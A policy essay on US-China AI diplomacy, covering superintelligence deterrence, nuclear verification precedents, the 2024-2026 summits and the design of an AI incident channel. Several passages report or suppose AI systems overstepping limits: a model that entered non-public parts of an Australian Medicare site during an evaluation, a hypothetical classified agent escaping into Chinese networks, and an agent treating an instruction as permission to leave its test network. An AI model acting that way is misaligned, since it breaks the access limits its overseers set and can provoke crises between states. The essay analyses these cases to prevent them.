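Some strategists would rely on threats instead of inspections. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that saw a rival getting close would sabotage the project, by means ranging from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage each side from seeking that dominance. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

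Under MAIM, a state must recognise the danger and act before a rival's project succeeds, whereas under the nuclear doctrine it retaliates after an attack that it can hardly fail to notice. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can recognise the danger in time (*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, AI Frontiers, 2025).

Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm may matter more and leave no visible trace. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed comparatively little computing. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and there are many laboratories to watch. Spying could make matters worse, since an agent who monitors a laboratory can also steal its methods.

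Wrongly detecting a secret programme could be disastrous, and so could missing a real one. In Arnold's example, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack, or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Fear of missing a real threat makes a mistaken attack more likely, as it does in preventive wars generally.

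Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They consider frontier projects easy enough to find and disrupt, because the data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most laboratories is poor. They most want to deter AI research that runs without human involvement, with each generation of models building the next. One critic thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that it would take months to years in most projections.

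They also argue that threats need not be precise to work. Rivals have not shut down the American power grid, although Washington has never specified which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. Their version of MAIM includes gradual escalation, talks about dangerous activities and, eventually, verification, so states would not have to depend on spies forever.

The reply is convincing for a huge training project in a known data centre. It is much weaker for a hidden cluster or an adapted copy of an existing model, and it does not explain how a rival could tell from outside that a known data centre had switched to automated research. Every race suffers from poor visibility, but a threat of sabotage makes the mistakes more dangerous. Under MAIM, a state that overestimates its rival may bomb a cloud service instead of just wasting money, as it would in an ordinary race.

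Suppose that one in ten large AI projects is a bid for dominance, and that intelligence services recognise 79 per cent of these but also wrongly flag 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would identify 79 bids for dominance and wrongly flag 180 harmless projects, so about seven in ten alarms would be false. A government could reduce the errors by demanding an inspection before it attacked, but a rival that expected sabotage would have good reason not to show inspectors where its chips were.

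## What rivals have told each other about nuclear weapons and AI

Countries have sometimes exchanged military secrets even when they expected the worst of each other. Washington and Moscow exchanged data from missile tests under the START and New START arms treaties, and in 1988 each let the other's scientists measure one of its nuclear explosions. The United States and China have shared far less about AI, and their agreements on it are mostly about how they will hold talks.

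### Missile test data

During a flight test, instruments on the missile radio their readings to engineers on the ground. A rival that intercepts these signals, known as telemetry, can work out how much the missile carries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the last stage's engine exerts a force of 200,000 newtons and the accelerometer reads 80 metres per second squared just before the fuel runs out. Force divided by acceleration gives a mass of 2,500 kilograms. If the empty stage weighs 1,000 kilograms, the payload weighs 1,500 kilograms.

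Such figures mattered under SALT II, the arms treaty the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979. It allowed each side only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A modified missile counted as new if, among other things, its payload differed from the old one's by more than 5 per cent. Each side could encrypt its telemetry, except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

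The exception led to a dispute that the two sides never settled. When the Reagan administration accused Moscow of encrypting too much, Soviet officials asked which signals the Americans needed. Washington refused to specify them, because a precise answer would have shown what American listening posts could pick up and how well analysts understood it.

The START treaty of 1991 required each side, with a few exceptions, to broadcast its missile telemetry unencrypted, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Because the treaty covered almost all telemetry, neither side had to reveal which signals it wanted. The data helped each side check the treaty's limits on the payload of missiles and the number of warheads they carried.

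New START, which took effect in 2011, did not limit payload, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance. They still exchanged it for an equal number of launches, up to five a year, but each country chose which of its own launches to share. During the negotiations Russian officials had complained that an equal exchange would favour the Americans, since Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones that Russia already knew well. Letting each side choose made the exchange acceptable to Moscow, but also much less informative.

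Even this limited exchange depended on good relations. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a weapon from being armed without a code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Soviet Union later used locks of its own, though it is hard to tell how much American hints influenced them.

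The United States was less willing to share later. It did not give China the locks when Chinese specialists showed interest in the 1990s. After 2001 it spent about $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but again withheld the locks. Pakistani officers feared that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) attributes such differences partly to the complexity of the technology. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech and leave the other side's engineers to develop it. Sharing a complex system requires experts from both countries to work together for a long time, and they may expose details of the weapons as they do so. Governments permit this only if they have built up considerable trust, often through earlier contacts between scientists. By the 1990s American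 locks were closely integrated with the warheads' electronics, so explaining how they worked would have revealed more than McNaughton's speech had.

Even if Ding's explanation is right, politics also mattered. In the late 1990s Congress was investigating allegations that China had stolen American warhead designs, which would have made even a simple transfer difficult. Sharing a safety device can also harm the country that shares it, because a recipient that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units or keep more of them ready to fire.

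### The joint experiment of 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect for 16 years, largely because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet scientists preferred to use seismic waves recorded at a distance. The Reagan administration considered that method accurate only to within a factor of two, so a reading of 150 kilotons could mean anything from 75 to 300. The administration wanted to lay a cable in a hole near the explosion. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and the speed of the wave indicates the size of the explosion.

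The visitors measured the shock wave with a cable that had to be so close to the bomb that it could also pick up electrical signals from the first instant of the explosion. Those signals might have revealed something about the weapon's design. Equipment that blocked them let the host protect the design without preventing the measurement.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side also gave the other data on five earlier tests. The data helped the seismologists because the rock at Semipalatinsk transmits waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size causes a stronger signal there.

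In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new protocol that provided for both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment succeeded in part because it addressed a narrow question, used equipment that both sides could examine beforehand, and had the support of two leaders who wanted an agreement. It did not remove the political obstacles by itself, but it showed that scientists could measure an explosion without exposing a warhead, which answered one of the objections to the treaty.

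There has been no comparable experiment with AI. American and Chinese officials have not publicly measured anything together, and none of their statements on AI requires either side to hand over test data.

### From Geneva to Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the American account mentioned the risks of advanced systems and the need to improve safety, while the Chinese account only listed AI with subjects such as counter-narcotics.

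The first meeting took place in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it was about military uses of AI, but that the United States sent technical experts led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted into politics and trade. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American technology restrictions. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that unofficial experts from the two countries, many with close ties to their governments, were holding more detailed talks in Thailand at about the same time.

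In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that neither side gave anything up. Each already thought the policy sensible, and the diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. This existing agreement made the statement possible, but it also limits the statement's value as evidence that the two countries could agree on something that constrained them.

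The statement covers the final decision but not the information behind it. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. The Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he suggests more detailed rules on assessing and controlling the risks. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, similarly recommends that experts work out what human control means in practice. No such rules have been published.

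### Three summits in 2026

The official talks lapsed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Four days after the visit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no agenda, but the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, and expected talks within four to eight weeks.

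They took four months. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Putting AI in a forum led by trade officials allowed the talks to resume, but those officials have no authority over armed forces.

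President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments published nearly identical sentences about AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. Both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text called it AI. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term.

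The difference between AI and superintelligence could matter when someone has to decide whether an incident qualifies. A simple image-recognition program in a drone is AI, but few people would call it superintelligent.

The Chinese text lists the AI channel among eight numbered results and separately adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). The item on the AI channel does not mention the military, and the sentence on the memorandum does not mention AI. The Associated Press noted that the Chinese statement gave few details (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). An incident caused by a classified military AI system could therefore fall under both arrangements or neither.

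On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next talks to include ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary did not list these subjects. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In an interview the next day, Bessent announced their understanding on human involvement in military decisions. He also mentioned other safeguards without describing them, and insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, according to AsiaOne. Four days before the interview, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

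In the Chinese readout, Xi called on both countries to prevent the security risks of AI and keep it "always under human control" (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). This is broader than Bessent's version but much vaguer, and the sentence does not mention military decisions. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). After the May summit, the China specialist Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the phrase.

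| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about Chinese misuse | Objections to American restrictions | Discussed, without a published result |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Human control of nuclear use | The nuclear decision only |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Keeping models from non-state actors | A dialogue with no stated agenda | Not mentioned |
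| Washington, September 2026 | "Super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | Unclear; separate plan for military crises |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans in military decisions, according to Bessent | AI "always under human control" | Covered in the American account |

Trump and Xi could clarify the military understanding when they meet for the fourth time this year, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

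### What an alert would have to say

An incident in Australia illustrates how hard it would be to give a useful warning. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

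Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI did not have to protect a secret military programme. Suppose instead that the agent had escaped from a classified American exercise and entered a Chinese government network. Chinese officials would want to know several things, each of which would reveal something about the programme:

| Information in the alert | Why China would need it | What it could reveal |
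|---|---|---|
| The agent is American and entered by mistake | To judge whether an attack has begun | That the programme exists and can break into networks |
| Which systems it entered, and when | To find it | How closely the Americans can track it |
| Whether it is still active and what it can do | To decide whether to disconnect equipment | The agent's abilities |
| How to recognise and stop it | To remove it | Signs that could expose other American agents |
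| Which safeguards failed | To judge whether it could happen again | Weaknesses in the American system |

The United States could send this information in stages. A first message could identify the network, admit that an American system had entered it unintentionally, and name someone to contact. This would reveal the programme's existence but little about its methods. Chinese engineers could then disconnect the affected computers while American officials decided what else to release. But if the agent was still spreading or had reached a power grid, the engineers would need the technical signs quickly, even if sharing them risked exposing other operations.

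Three months would be too slow, and even the existing Defense Telephone Link between the U.S. and Chinese militaries may be, because arranging a call requires 48 hours' notice. Karson and Koh cite this delay in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* as a reason for a dedicated AI channel. If an AI agent were active in a sensitive network, the first alert would have to arrive within hours. That is realistic only if officials have already approved the wording and the authority to disclose classified facts.

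Speed also affects whether the other side believes the message. Suppose one in ten American agents in Chinese networks is there by accident, and Washington reports every accident. Once China has discovered an agent, Washington also has a reason to pass off a deliberate operation as an accident. If it does so half the time, the probability that such a report is true is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18 per cent.

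Washington has little reason to expose a successful operation before China discovers the agent. If it falsely reported only one operation in a hundred as an accident at that stage, a warning would be true about 92 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a warning sent before discovery is much more credible than an explanation given afterwards.

A late explanation can fail even if it is detailed. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The next month an American envoy travelled to Beijing and explained how intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency and why their databases had not caught the error. The Chinese government called the explanation unconvincing.

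### Which incidents should count

The public statements do not specify what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what the receiving government should do. Christopher LaRoche, an analyst cited by EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

A low threshold for reporting AI incidents would produce too many alerts. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, cites a British organisation's count of 1,664 incidents of uncontrolled AI behaviour by August 2026, including 306 in July. Reporting every July incident would have meant about ten alerts a day.

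A high threshold could exclude incidents that matter. Karson and Koh's proposal would cover events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response. The Medicare breach would probably not have qualified, since it caused little direct harm. An intrusion into a Chinese nuclear command network that caused just as little harm could still start a crisis, because of what Chinese officers might think it meant. For military incidents, the threshold should therefore depend on the type of system affected as well as the damage.

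One nuclear precedent dates from 1971, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The rule covered a few unmistakably dangerous events and did not require either side to describe the weapon's design.

Governments would also have to decide what to do about errors that never reach the other country's computers. Huxiu retells a CNN report that, in spring 2026, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot to analyse information on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's output wrongly identified the ship as carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst stopped the operation. CNN reportedly had four sources, and the Pentagon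 declined to comment.

If this account is right, China would have seen only American forces approaching its ship. A warning that an AI system had made an error would have been useful if the forces had boarded the ship, but it would also have disclosed how special operations forces used AI. Once the operation was cancelled, Washington had little reason to say anything. Huxiu treats the case as the direct cause of the new channel because CNN published its story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has made that connection, and Bessent had been discussing AI talks since May.

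Huxiu also reports that the two sides have not agreed who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China does not want Washington alone to define such a threat. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging reports of safety incidents, but says China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone.

### Who would answer, and what they could admit

Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because military contacts are especially vulnerable to political disputes. In one version of their proposal, the State Department would work with the US government's AI testing centre, and China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. These agencies could discuss a commercial model competently.

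The staff of a civilian channel might know nothing about a classified system. The State Department's duty officer may lack access to the programme and be unable to confirm that the agent is American. China's foreign ministry cannot give orders to the PLA, which answers to the Central Military Commission. So a civilian channel would need a cleared military officer on each side who could check quickly and approve a short reply. Karson and Koh mention the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a possible model. It has a State Department director and a senior military officer as deputy.

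In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose talks that include the military from the start. They base the proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which U.S. and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Military and non-military groups would agree on definitions, set up notification procedures and review incidents. Regular meetings would let officials practise on less sensitive cases, though a political dispute could disrupt the meetings.

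It may also be unclear whose agent caused the incident. A Chinese military unit and a criminal gang can run the same open model, and either could operate through rented servers in a third country, so identifying the model would not identify the user. Karson and Koh exclude attribution from their channel and would handle clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. This would keep the channel from filling with accusations, but a government that reports its own military agent is still admitting responsibility. It may not know at first whether the agent malfunctioned or someone in another classified compartment ordered the intrusion.

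Officials can express regret without admitting fault. In April 2001 an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew for 11 days after they made an emergency landing. Washington secured their release with a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal permission, but it did not accept blame for the collision. A government sending an AI alert could similarly confirm an unintended entry without conceding that the programme behind it was illegal. This would be harder if the agent came from an espionage operation and had gone further than its operators intended.

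### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and technical experts to exchange information about a few shared dangers, including cyberattacks, AI help with biological weapons, and serious errors in systems that control infrastructure. Each side would describe how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, without negotiating over the other's conduct. They would not discuss export controls. This is the easiest plan to carry out because neither side has to wait for a concession. But it would mostly leave out classified military systems, and the two countries could follow it fully and still learn nothing new about each other's most dangerous uses of AI.

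The CNAS paper argues that military AI is the easiest part of the subject, because the American and Chinese governments both want to avoid accidental war. It suggests discussing what should happen if an AI system attacks the wrong computer network or two countries' autonomous ships collide. American diplomats could start from the Political Declaration of 2023, though China has not endorsed it. Discussing hypothetical collisions would reveal less than discussing current deployments. But if officials asked how a particular ship behaves when it loses contact with its operators, the answers would soon involve classified information.

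Erica Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures. She thinks they might make accidental escalation less likely while the rivalry continues, but that people should not judge them as arms control. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, President Biden's former national security adviser goes further and argues that such diplomacy is necessary because the competition is intense.

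Sceptics point to China's behaviour in earlier crises. China did not answer calls on the leaders' hotline after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 or the Hainan collision in 2001, according to Karson and Koh. It cancelled several military dialogues after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a heroic assumption" that the PLA would pick up the phone in a crisis. He added that conversations can prevent unintended escalation but not deliberate escalation, and that the two countries' claims in the western Pacific may be incompatible.

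This is strong evidence against relying on a military hotline, but it does not show that a civilian one would do better. In 2022 China also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking, so it can refuse civilian contact too when it wants to show anger.

The record on promises is also poor. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets through cyberattacks. The thefts seemed to fall at first, but by 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement. CNAS accepts that such cases call for caution but does not think they justify refusing to talk. A channel for warnings depends less on the other side keeping its word, because a government that judges a warning to be true can use it without trusting the sender's other promises.

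American motives can also cause distrust. In July, former US officials argued that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (reported in Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may help win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to send people who know little.

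### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Nuclear locks were relatively safe to discuss because a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. AI safety methods vary much more in whether they make a system more powerful. MacCarthy and Schonander list test procedures, alignment and ways of keeping a model inside a controlled environment among the possible subjects, but some of these are riskier to discuss than others.

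| Knowledge | What the rival would need | Likely effect on the rival's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of past failures | A short written account | Very small |
| Rules for human approval, logs and emergency shutdown | A general explanation | Small, though officers may use AI more widely |
| Ways to test whether a model escapes control | The method, without private tasks or scores | Small |
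| Tests of hacking or weapons knowledge | Detailed tasks | Possibly large, because the tasks can also train a model |
| Software for containing agents | Code and perhaps joint work | Small, but the code may reveal weaknesses |
| Training methods for alignment | Detailed recipes | Often significant |

Alignment methods are the most doubtful item to share because they can make a model more useful as well as safer. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of a model without that training that was more than 100 times larger. A state that gave a rival such a technique would also give it a better product. Reducing errors has a similar effect in military systems, since a targeting system that reports fewer false targets is safer for civilians but also more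 effective against the enemy.

Descriptions of failures are a better place to begin. A government could report that an agent had treated a routine instruction as permission to leave its test network, and that a second, independent barrier had stopped it. Engineers elsewhere could check their own systems for the same fault without learning the model or its mission. As with McNaughton's speech, sharing the idea would be enough. Officials would still have to remove details that identified a programme, which might leave nothing useful to share if the failure was very unusual.

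Officials could also practise the exchange before they had a real secret to protect. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian proposes scenario exercises that the two countries would run together or in parallel. Officials could imagine that an AI agent had escaped, write the first alert and see whether the other side understood it. The exercise would also show whether duty officers could reach someone with authority at night, and neither country would have to disclose a working system.
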